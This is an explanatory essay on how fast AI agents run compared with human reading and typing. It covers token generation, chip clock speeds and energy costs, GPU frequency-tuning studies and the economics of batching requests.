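# How fast AI agents will run: hardware, energy, the price of speed and human oversight

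## What AI running speed means and how it compares with human thought

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a compiler or a web browser between them. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the model produces text, which is partly up to the company operating it. The company can give each request a large share of its hardware, which makes answers fast but each word expensive, or run many requests together, which is slower for each user but much cheaper.

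Will the cheapest way to run agents make them much faster than people, or only somewhat faster and very numerous? The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that break into parts. The guide compares the two using the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would.

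A fast agent and a large number of slow agents pose different problems for supervisors. A fast agent can finish before its supervisor has read what it is doing, while a supervisor of a thousand slow agents has the work of all thousand to read.

### Tokens, serial speed and throughput

Language models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The exact count depends on the text's spelling, capitalization and language, and on the model's encoding.

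Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes its input, such as the user's instructions, a file or the output of a tool. All of that text exists from the start, so the chip can work on its tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each new token ordinarily needs another pass through all the model's layers, and that pass can't start until the previous token is written, because that token is part of its input. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 1,000 sequential passes.

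An AI model's speed can mean its serial speed or its throughput. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that the model generates for one request. Throughput is the number that the machine generates for all its requests together. Suppose each pass through the model takes 20 milliseconds and generates one token per request. The machine makes 50 passes a second, so a single user sees 50 tokens per second. If each pass handles 100 requests (a batch size of 100) and still takes 20 milliseconds, throughput rises to 5,000 tokens per second. Each user still sees 50, because work on other people's requests doesn't help generate the next token in their own.

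Serial speed is therefore the number to set beside human thought. Throughput decides how many agents a machine can run at once.

### How fast people read, speak and type

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English averaged 238 words a minute on non-fiction and 260 on fiction, and most read non-fiction at between 175 and 300. These averages are lower than the 300 that psychologists had repeated for decades. Reading aloud averages 183 words a minute, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180. But *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a later comparison of reading with listening, cites studies in which listeners could still understand speech at up to about 275 words a minute. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 120 words a minute for skilled typing and 160 for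 a comfortable pace of narration.

Dividing these rates by 0.75 words per token, and then by 60, converts them from words per minute to tokens per second. The last column compares them with a model that writes 50 tokens per second, a figure that has been used before in this debate.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model at 50 tokens per second is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
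| Skilled typing | 120 | 2.7 | 19 times |
| Narration at a comfortable pace | 160 | 3.6 | 14 times |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 12 times |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 9 times |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | 9 times |
| Fastest speech that listeners follow well | 275 | 6.1 | 8 times |

The typing row compares how fast agents and people produce text. The non-fiction row is more relevant to a supervisor, because it shows whether a person could keep up with the agent's output by reading it. At 50 tokens per second, or 2,250 words a minute, nobody could. Brysbaert cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues which found that people cannot read above 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. Even scanning for particular words runs at only about 650 words a minute, or some 14 tokens per second, on an older estimate by the psychologist Ronald Carver.

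The table does not compare human and AI reading speeds. The AI equivalent of reading is prefill, which runs in parallel and is much faster than decode.

### Ten bits per second

Words per minute measures only the speed of language. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology wanted a measure that would cover both typing and card games, so they chose bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million, so a person who takes a few seconds to think of one produces 20 bits at a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

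Their calculation for the typist starts with a skilled typist's speed of two words a second, at five characters a word, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when given random characters. The same method gives similar rates for other skills. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds, and since the cube has roughly 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, they absorb about 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards reaches about 18 bits per second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft about 10.

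The figure's omissions are deliberate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains the rule using a keyboard. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not count.

The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the survey's table has entries well above it, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages. Much of that spread comes from how the information is measured. The information in speech depends on how well the listener can predict it, so an estimate made with a poor predictor comes out too high. The figure of 39 comes from predicting each syllable using only the one before it. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, used language models instead,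 and found 28 bits per second for English audiobooks with a small model and 25 with a much larger one. For everyday conversation, where much of the talk is filler, *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts the rate at 13. Better predictors would lower all of these estimates a little further.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in December 2024 that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight", but that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. That seems right, but it matters little here because people mostly give language models work that humans do consciously.

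If a token is roughly four characters and each character carries about one bit, a model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 200 bits per second, twenty times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister expect future machines to have "cognition at kilobits/s", which would start at about 250 tokens per second by this conversion. But bits per second is a poor measure of thinking, because a program that printed random characters would score higher than any language model without thinking at all.

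Zheng and Meister also observe that people pursue one train of thought at a time, which bears on the choice between fast agents and many agents. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a huge advantage when playing against the clock. A machine running a batch of 100 requests also works through each request one step at a time, but it processes all 100 in parallel.

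### The argument from switching speeds

Some people have predicted speed advantages far larger than twenty times a typist's pace by comparing the components of computers and brains. Bostrom makes this comparison in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the research group AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a rate ten million times higher. Signals in the brain also travel at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light.

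Bostrom concluded that because the brain's parts are so slow, it has to do many things in parallel, and anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. Machines have an advantage in running the many useful algorithms that need longer sequences. He did not say that an artificial mind would think ten million times faster than a human one, although readers have often taken the comparison that way.

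Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument more explicit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get*, they allow that one transistor switch may do much less than one neural spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If imitating one spike takes 1,000 switches in series, a billion switches a second can imitate a million spikes a second, and the machine would still be 10,000 times faster than the brain.

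They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits and don't claim to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron needs. The comparison also assumes circuits built to do the brain's work directly, with enough transistors available for every neuron. Chips that run language models are built very differently, so we can learn very little from the comparison about how fast they produce a thought.

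### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

Ege Erdil's reply focused on that gap more than a year before the book came out. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) traces the delays from the processor's clock to the finished token.

A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for language models, ticks about once per nanosecond. Nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next level 200 to 350. The basic operation in a language model is the multiplication of two large grids of numbers, called matrices, and once all the overheads add up the A100 cannot complete even the smallest such multiplication in less than about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units properly busy takes around 100 microseconds. A big model has perhaps 100 layers, with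 at least two multiplications in each that must happen in sequence, so about 200 in all. Then

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

The clock ticks about 28 million times in 20 milliseconds, so the factor of ten million is a poor guide to how fast an AI runs. Erdil also made clear that this delay limits only sequential tokens, because the same chip can serve many other requests in that time.

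Erdil described 50 tokens per second as not too far from human reading speed, although the table above shows a ninefold gap. More importantly, he gave this as the reason why nobody served models much faster, but providers soon did. His follow-up, *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), reports that the provider Fireworks was serving Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), at about 150 tokens per second. The 8-billion-parameter version ran at about 400, and both used ordinary GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has reached 1,500 tokens per second on specialised chips from Cerebras.

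The 2024 post's estimate failed because it assumed 100 microseconds per multiplication. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and by Erdil's 2025 count each has four multiplications in sequence, which makes 320. At 150 tokens per second, with one token per pass, each multiplication gets about 21 microseconds. Operators can reach that by splitting each multiplication across several chips, which leaves each chip partly idle. The post's own figures allowed for higher speeds. At the bare minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, its 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. At 1,500 tokens per second, each of the 320 multiplications would get only 2 microseconds, less than an A100 needs to do anything at all, and that speed was reached on a different kind of chip.

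The rest of the argument is better supported. AI speeds are now 3 to 30 times Erdil's figure, but no plausible revision of that figure comes close to the ratio of processor clock speed to neural firing rate.

Readers of the post raised a fair objection: if the clock tick is the wrong timescale for a chip, the single spike is probably the wrong one for a brain, since useful mental work takes much longer than one firing. The overheads on both sides may cancel. A crude way to check is to count useful steps in sequence. Bostrom allows the brain about 100 a second, while a model running at 50 tokens per second, with 200 matrix multiplications per token, performs 10,000. The resulting ratio of 100 is larger than the comparison with typing suggests and 100,000 times smaller than the ratio from clock speeds. Nobody knows whether a matrix multiplication is worth more than one step in the brain, less,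 or the same.

### What tokens per second leaves out

Another reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* used Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second to argue against him, suggesting that AI already thinks faster than people, quality aside. That speed is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 lines an hour, which the reader put at no less than 100 times what a programmer writes.

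Erdil answered that speed can't be compared without considering quality, because the two trade off. A model with fewer layers needs fewer steps to produce each token, but it writes worse text. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, produced tokens faster than its successor GPT-4, but GPT-4 solved any problem of some difficulty sooner, if GPT-3.5 solved it at all.

The two Llama models do very different amounts of work per token. A model of this type performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the small one, at 400 tokens per second, does about 6.4 trillion operations a second for its user, and the large one, at 150 tokens per second, does about 21 trillion. The large model therefore does more than three times as much arithmetic per second, even though it produces tokens less than half as fast.

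For this reason, Erdil preferred to measure speed by arithmetic, and he used that measure to argue that machines did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He used an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10 to the power 15 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip can do. A leading model of the time needed between 10 to the power 11 and 10 to the power 12 operations per token. At the brain's rate of arithmetic, such a model could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, far more than the 50 that users saw.

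But this measure is also flawed. As one commenter pointed out, a chip's rating describes the arithmetic a user can get out of it, while the figure for the brain describes the activity inside it and how much arithmetic a simulation of that activity would need. Nobody can write down the answers to a quadrillion multiplications a second. A more efficient process might also reach the same conclusions as the brain with a fraction of the work.

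The number of tokens behind an answer also varies. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI notes that its count of output tokens can include internal reasoning that the user never sees. At 50 tokens per second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer takes about 200 seconds, much longer than a typist would need to type the answer. Another problem may need no reasoning. Tokens per second is therefore a good measure for comparing the same model on the same work at different settings, which is how providers sell speed, but a weak guide for comparing different models.

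Perhaps the most sensible suggestion in the discussion was to compare times only on tasks that both humans and AI can do, since neither is faster at a problem that one of them cannot solve. The commenter who proposed this thought language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people on such tasks. Even on shared tasks, the speed difference depends on difficulty. Erdil gave the example of chess in 1997, when an engine on a home computer could match the best humans if it had vastly more thinking time. On easy positions, the same engine was presumably much faster than they were.

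### Whether human pace is any kind of limit

None of this is a reason for machines to stay near human speed. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues this in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, starting from the Cerebras demonstration, in which a model running at 1,500 tokens per second completed a task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern thinks the same task might take 10 milliseconds with enough money and effort.

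The proposed time savings come from every level of the system. Programming languages could be terser, with large vocabularies, so that a program takes only a handful of tokens. Developers could prune the model's long written reasoning, which Gwern considers highly wasteful, or train the model to reason in a few internal passes. They could also shrink the model and merge its layers, so that fewer steps must run one after another. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, or build a chip with one model's parameters permanently wired in. For comparison, a virtual-reality headset draws a new view about every 10 milliseconds on battery power.

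Gwern also explains why speed might matter even without greater intelligence. In contests, a simple system that reacts faster can beat a cleverer one, as in high-frequency trading, where a nanosecond's lead may win most of the trades. A robotic hand with a high-speed camera never loses at rock-paper-scissors, because it detects the opponent's throw in time to counter it.

This is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The 10-millisecond figure depends on many separate speedups multiplying together, and some of them would probably interfere with each other, since a model that developers have cut down repeatedly is unlikely to be as capable as the original. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds, so it is unclear who would pay for that speed.

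In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on inference chips imagined giving every parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model its own multiplying circuit. The engineer estimated that, with 2024 manufacturing technology, this could run about a million times faster than the brain and would need more than 300,000 times the silicon of one H100. Erdil objected that signals take time to cross that much hardware, and that each layer must still wait for the one before. A single sheet of silicon big enough for a brain-sized network would be over a kilometre across, and the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer replied that the design could use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, though with some delay between them.

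That engineering dispute may never need settling, because the discussion also gives an economic reason not to build such a fast system. The same chips and power earn more in slower systems that share their hardware among many users.

The most interesting objection to Erdil also concerns power. One commenter roughly estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of working silicon, and a brain about 0.01. Chips can therefore use far more power in a given volume, and they usually use it to run faster. The commenter took this as evidence that silicon will one day run brain-like computations at many times the brain's speed. It may well be, but electricity costs rise with speed. By the estimate Erdil used, the brain does about as much computing as an H100 but uses 20 watts, compared with the chip's 700.

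## Energy and the cost of running a chip faster

Electricity costs rise with speed because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a faster clock. The clock is the regular signal that synchronizes the chip's circuits, and its frequency is the number of ticks per second. Raising the frequency is the most direct way to speed up a chip, but it does little to make a language model generate text faster.

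### Why a faster clock needs a higher voltage

Gonzalez (1997), in *Low-Power Processor Design*, starts from the energy it takes to switch one wire in a chip from zero to one. This draws CV² from the supply, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Half of that energy turns into heat at once, and the other half when the wire switches back to zero. The power that a chip spends on switching is therefore proportional to

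capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Running a chip faster generally requires a higher voltage. Every circuit has to finish switching before the next clock tick, and it switches faster at a higher voltage because more current flows. As a rough rule, voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency. Power then rises as the cube of frequency and energy per operation as the square, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power and four times the energy per operation. If the voltage could stay the same, doubling the speed would take twice the power for half the time, and each operation would use the same energy as before.

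Energy per operation rises only approximately as the square of frequency. In the formula Gonzalez uses, a circuit's delay is proportional to V/(V − Vt)^α, where V is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, and α was about 1.3 to 1.5 for chips of the late 1990s. If α is 1.4, energy per operation rises as frequency to the power 0.6 when the supply voltage is one and a half times the threshold, 1.8 at three times and 2.3 at four times. Slowing down a chip therefore saves a lot of energy if it runs far above its threshold voltage, but little if it runs near it. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, calculated the same pattern for a basic circuit, in which a small increase in speed required about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

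When work splits into parallel parts, two units running at half speed do as much as one at full speed and use less energy, only a quarter as much under the square rule. Handing out the work and collecting the results also takes energy, but usually not much. This is the physical argument for using many slow processors instead of one fast one, though it means buying more processors.

### Exchange rates between energy and time

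Faster chips tend to use more energy, so a fair comparison between chips has to count both speed and energy. *Energy dissipation in general purpose microprocessors* (Gonzalez and Horowitz, 1996) compares processors by their energy-delay product, which is the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes, with lower values being better. Power alone is a poor guide because slowing a chip's clock reduces it. Energy per operation isn't much better, because a chip can reach a low figure by running at a voltage so low that it becomes very slow.

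Different measures of efficiency can rank the same two chips in opposite order. Gonzalez lists Digital's 21164 processor, which drew 50 watts and scored 426 on a standard speed test, and the MIPS R4200, which drew 1.8 watts and scored 42.5. The R4200 did nearly three times as much work per joule. By energy-delay product, the 21164 was 3.6 times better because it was ten times as fast.

*ET^2* (Martin, Nyströem and Penzes) gives speed more weight by multiplying energy by the square of the time. If energy rises as the square of frequency, this measure is the same at every voltage. A designer can then compare two circuits without first deciding what voltage each will run at. On this measure, the 21164 is better by a factor of 36.

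All these measures have the form energy × time^n. Making a chip 1% faster breaks even if it takes n% more energy, which is 1% for the energy-delay product and 2% for the measure with time squared. Physics doesn't determine how many joules an hour of waiting is worth, so that value is a judgment. *Camel* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the judgment explicit for a small computer with limited power. It scores each setting by a weighted average of energy and waiting time, and lets the user change the weights. With equal weights, the best of 49 settings had a clock speed of 816 megahertz, below the maximum of 931.

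A company that runs models in a data centre doesn't have to pick an exponent, since chip time and electricity both have market prices.

### The cheapest clock speed

Suppose a chip costs h dollars an hour without electricity and performs f operations an hour. Energy costs p dollars per unit, and each operation uses a·f^n units, where a is a constant for that chip. The cost of one operation is

h/f + p·a·f^n.

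A faster clock spreads the hourly cost over more operations, but makes each operation use more energy. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to f is zero:

−h/f² + n·p·a·f^(n−1) = 0, which gives h/f = n × p·a·f^n.

At the cheapest clock speed, spending on hardware is n times spending on energy. With n = 2, energy should be a third of the total cost. If it is less than a third, the operator would save money by running the chip faster.

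If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, electricity included, and draws 1 kilowatt with its share of the server and cooling, then electricity at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour makes up 7 cents of the hourly price, or 3.5%. That is far below a third, so by this rule the chip runs much too slowly. The table shows what the work the H100 now does in an hour would cost at different speeds if power always followed the cube rule.

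| Clock speed, relative to today's | Power | Hardware cost | Energy cost | Total | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 kW | $3.86 | $0.02 | $3.88 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 kW | $1.93 | $0.07 | $2.00 | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 kW | $1.29 | $0.16 | $1.44 | 11% |
| 2 | 8 kW | $0.97 | $0.28 | $1.25 | 22% |
| 2.4 | 14 kW | $0.80 | $0.40 | $1.21 | 33% |
| 3 | 27 kW | $0.64 | $0.63 | $1.27 | 50% |

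The cheapest clock speed is 2.4 times today's, but no H100 can reach it, because the chip would have to get rid of 14 kilowatts of heat and too high a voltage makes a chip unreliable. So when electricity is cheap, heat and voltage limit the clock speed long before the power bill does. Electricity would have to be worth about $1 per kilowatt-hour, 14 times the assumed price, for today's clock speed to be the cheapest.

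The kilowatt figure is the least certain input. The H100's 700 watts is an upper limit, and chips that serve language models often draw much less. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a median of 312.5 watts for an H100 running small models. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports 147 to 292 watts in most of its tests of decode, the writing phase, on an H200, a chip of the same generation with faster memory. If the chip draws 312.5 watts and the allowance for server and cooling shrinks in proportion, energy falls to about 1.6% of the cost, which strengthens the case for a fast clock.

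Prices would have to change a lot to reverse the result. If the rent halved to $1 and electricity doubled to $0.14, energy would still be only 14% of the cost, and the cheapest clock speed would be about 1.45 times today's.

### Sites that run out of power

All this assumes that the operator can buy as much electricity as it wants. When a data centre is already drawing all the power its grid connection allows, a kilowatt-hour is worth what it would earn in its best alternative use, usually running another chip, rather than the price on the bill.

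If an operator can get any number of H100s for $1.93 an hour, excluding electricity, but has no spare power, then power limits how many chips it can run. If each chip earns $2.90 an hour, another kilowatt would run one more chip and bring in 97 cents an hour after paying for it. Power is then worth about $1 per kilowatt-hour, and today's clock speed is the right one.

Now suppose each chip earns $4 an hour, which leaves $2.07 per kilowatt before the electricity bill. Slowing every clock by 28% would cut each chip's power to 38% of what it was, so the same site could run 2.6 times as many chips. Each would earn only $2.90 an hour, but the site would make $2.55 per kilowatt instead of $2.07. So the more a chip's work is worth, the slower a site short of power should run it, provided customers pay the same for tokens that arrive later. If chips cost almost nothing compared with power, only tokens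 per joule matter.

Real chips save less than this, because part of their power does not depend on the clock. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a clock five times slower cut power by a factor of only about 1.5. Running a chip more slowly can still save energy, but below some speed the chip uses more energy for the same work.

### Reversible computers and Hanson's fast minds

The economist Robin Hanson expects computers to move much further towards slow, energy-saving hardware (*A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson 2013). His argument starts from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Today's circuits in effect erase many bits in every operation. Hanson expected the energy per operation to fall to the minimum for erasing one bit around 2035. After that, computing could become more efficient only by erasing fewer bits, which is the aim of reversible computing.

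A reversible circuit has to change its state smoothly, and therefore slowly. The number of bits it erases per operation is proportional to its speed, so running at half speed halves the energy of each operation. This is the n = 1 case of the cost rule, which gives equal spending on hardware and energy. The clock speed that minimizes total cost is then proportional to the square root of h/p, the price of hardware relative to energy. If the price of hardware fell to a quarter and the price of energy stayed the same, owners would buy more hardware and run it at half the speed.

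A mind can run fast on slow circuits if it uses many of them in parallel. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are digital copies of human minds, and infers that they would run at up to a thousand times human speed. He estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so an hour of an em's experience costs the same at any of these speeds. This is plausible because a brain does much of its work in parallel, so a faster em can use more circuits side by side, each running at its cheapest clock speed.

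The cost rule therefore sets the speed of an em's circuits but not the speed of its mind, which depends on other factors, such as distance. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. Language models do not fit Hanson's assumption well, because they write one token at a time and extra hardware can speed that up only to a limited extent.

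Later work has supported the physics behind Hanson's argument. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out exactly how the heat from a reversible computer falls as it runs more slowly, and showed that some heat always remains (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The magazine calls AI the most promising application of reversible computing because so much of AI's computation runs in parallel.

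The economics look much less promising for now. Gonzalez found that related circuits, which recover part of the charge they use, needed more energy than ordinary ones at any given speed. They became attractive only at speeds too low for ordinary circuits to reach efficiently. And when energy is 3.5% of the cost, slower hardware saves on energy but adds to the much larger cost of hardware. Hanson's equal split would require much cheaper chips, much more expensive power, or both.

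### Measured energy at different clock speeds

Operators can set the clock speed of ordinary GPUs, so researchers can measure the trade-off directly. In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, on a server with eight Nvidia A100s. They varied the core clock, which drives the arithmetic units, from 210 to 1,410 megahertz and kept the memory clock fixed.

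Energy use followed a U-shaped curve as clock speed rose. For prefill, the reading phase, it was lowest at about 950 to 1,050 megahertz, roughly 70% of the maximum. For decode, the writing phase, it was lowest at a slower clock speed. On a recording of real chat traffic from Alibaba, with five requests a second, the server used the least energy near 750 megahertz, about 47% less than at its default setting.

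The left side of the U comes from static power, which the chip draws whenever it is on. Like rent, this energy use accumulates every second, so a slower clock spreads it over fewer operations. The same equation applies, and with n = 2, energy per operation is lowest where static power is twice the switching power.

Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, simulated a generic AI chip and found that a faster clock could lower total energy by finishing the work sooner. The best energy-delay product came at 1,200 to 1,400 megahertz, the top of the range they tried. But in their model of prefill, switching power rises only in proportion to frequency, as it does when voltage stays fixed. On a real chip, voltage has to rise too, so the benefit of a faster clock would stop at a lower frequency.

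GreenLLM is a controller that uses these curves. During decode, it adjusts the clock in small steps every 20 milliseconds, with a target of keeping 95% of the gaps between tokens under 100 milliseconds. In tests with recorded traffic, it cut energy use by up to 34%, with at most 3.5% more requests missing their time targets. The savings were largest when the machines had spare capacity. On the Alibaba traffic, they fell from 27.5% at one request per second to 6.8% at ten.

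GreenLLM made users wait longer when traffic was light. At the lowest loads, 90% of tokens arrived within 40 to 46 milliseconds of the previous one on the default setting, and within 60 to 66 milliseconds with GreenLLM. That is still faster than most people read, but an agent working alone would lose about a third of its speed.

Ye, Zhang and Tang (2025) tuned the clock for the energy-delay product instead in *AGFT*. They first ran 5,000 requests at every clock setting of an Nvidia A6000 between 210 and 1,800 megahertz, for each of five kinds of work. The best clock was 1,200 to 1,260 megahertz for ordinary requests, long answers and prompts the machine had mostly processed before. It was 1,365 to 1,395 megahertz for long inputs and heavy traffic.

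AGFT, their controller, finds such settings by trial and error while the machine is serving users. In a test on a sample of Microsoft Azure traffic with a 3-billion-parameter model, it experimented for roughly the first 14 minutes, and the average time per token during that period was 41% longer than normal. After the controller settled, the machine used 44.3% less energy than at the default setting and took 7.1% more time per token, and the energy-delay product was 40.3% lower. Over a 12-hour run that included the learning period, energy fell by 30.9% and the energy-delay product by 26.1%.

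These are large energy savings, but the energy-delay product overstates their value to most operators because it weights 1% of time the same as 1% of energy. At the H100 prices above, hardware costs 28 times as much as energy, so 1% of the chip's time costs as much as 28% of its energy. A 44% energy saving would lower the total cost by about 1.5%. AGFT also lost 2.2% of its throughput, and on a fully busy machine at those prices, that loss would cancel the saving. Slowing the clock makes sense when chips would otherwise sit idle or when the site is short of power.

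### Why decode barely needs a fast clock

The core clock has so little effect on decode speed because the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which has its own clock. A 4-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 8 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes at least 1.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.008 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Halving the core clock would raise this to 0.016 milliseconds, a difference too small for a reader to notice.

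Prefill is different because the chip uses each parameter it reads for many input tokens. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so a slower clock makes prefill slower. Serving many requests together has a similar effect on decode, because the requests share each reading of the parameters.

Ma and colleagues tested five models of about 4 billion parameters on one H200, with batches of 1 to 32 requests. Raising the clock setting from 1,590 to 1,980 megahertz increased power by about 9% but typically changed throughput by less than 0.1%. Lowering it to 780 megahertz saved 21 to 32% of decode energy on answers of about 1,000 tokens. Throughput fell by about 1% or less, except in one case, where it fell by 4%.

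Even this nearly free saving is hardly worth having for an operator with cheap electricity. If energy is 3.5% of the cost, cutting it by 21 to 32% saves 0.7 to 1.1%, and losing 1% of throughput costs about as much. At a site already using all its available power, the same setting would let the operator run 27 to 47% more GPUs, counting only the electricity the GPUs themselves use.

Operators who need to stay within a power limit often cap the power of each GPU instead of lowering its clock. A cap has little effect on decode, because the chip usually draws less power than the cap allows. With caps from 280 to 700 watts, throughput changed by less than 3% in most of the decode tests, and the clock did not change. A site that sets aside 700 watts for every chip running decode would leave more than half of that power unused.

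Savings are likely to be smaller in a busy commercial service, for two reasons. First, when large batches produced long answers, the chip did more work in each pass, and models with standard designs drew close to 700 watts. A 280-watt cap then cut throughput by as much as 44%, and for these models the saving from a lower clock fell below 10%. Second, the tests used a basic software mode that leaves the GPU idle between steps while it waits for instructions. At the default clock and with 1,000-token answers, the GPU was active less than half the time, so a slower clock could use up idle time before it delayed any tokens. Software that removes those gaps would leave less room to slow the clock without delaying tokens.

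Memory limits decode speed even without those software gaps. In the simulation by Atmer and colleagues, which had none, decode stopped getting faster once the clock reached somewhere between 400 and 600 megahertz, and arithmetic took less than a fifth of the time per token. The comparison of two real chips in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* also suggests that memory is the limit. The H200 version it tested has a lower peak rate of arithmetic than the H100 but reads memory 43% faster. When running a 3-billion-parameter model for one user, the H200 used 4.1 joules per token, compared with 6.7 for the H100.

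## Batching, or how requests share the cost of reading the model

When a chip writes tokens for many requests in the same pass, it reads the model's parameters once for all of them. Engineers call this batching, and it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decoding. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, said in an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

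### The critical batch size

Erdil's 2025 paper on the economics of inference starts with the simplest case: one chip, short requests, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. In each pass the chip reads the parameters and does the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the pass takes as long as the slower of the two:

time per pass = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C.

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the batch size, and C the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The time per pass is also how long each user waits for a token. The pass produces b tokens, so the chip time behind each token is

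GPU-seconds per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C.

The reading time per pass stays the same however many requests share it, while the arithmetic grows with each request. The two are equal at the critical batch size,

b* = pC/(2B).

Adding a request to a batch smaller than b* lowers the cost of every token without slowing anyone down. Once the batch reaches b*, further requests make everyone wait longer and no longer reduce the cost per token, so the operator should send them to a second copy of the model on another chip.

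The model's size cancels out of b*. The number format makes little difference either, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so halving p doubles C. The chip generation also matters little, because arithmetic speed and bandwidth have grown roughly together from the A100 to the B100. Pope puts the critical batch size at around 300 on most GPUs.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one chip

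An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from memory and perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 8 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Reading the model takes 21 milliseconds, so each user gets 47 tokens per second. The critical batch size is 2 × 10^15 / (2 × 3.3 × 10^12), or about 300. The table assumes a price of $2 an hour and leaves out the memory that each request needs for its own text.

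| Batch size | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 | 47 | $11.80 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 47 | 470 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 47 | 4,700 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |
| 1,200 | 84 ms | 12 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

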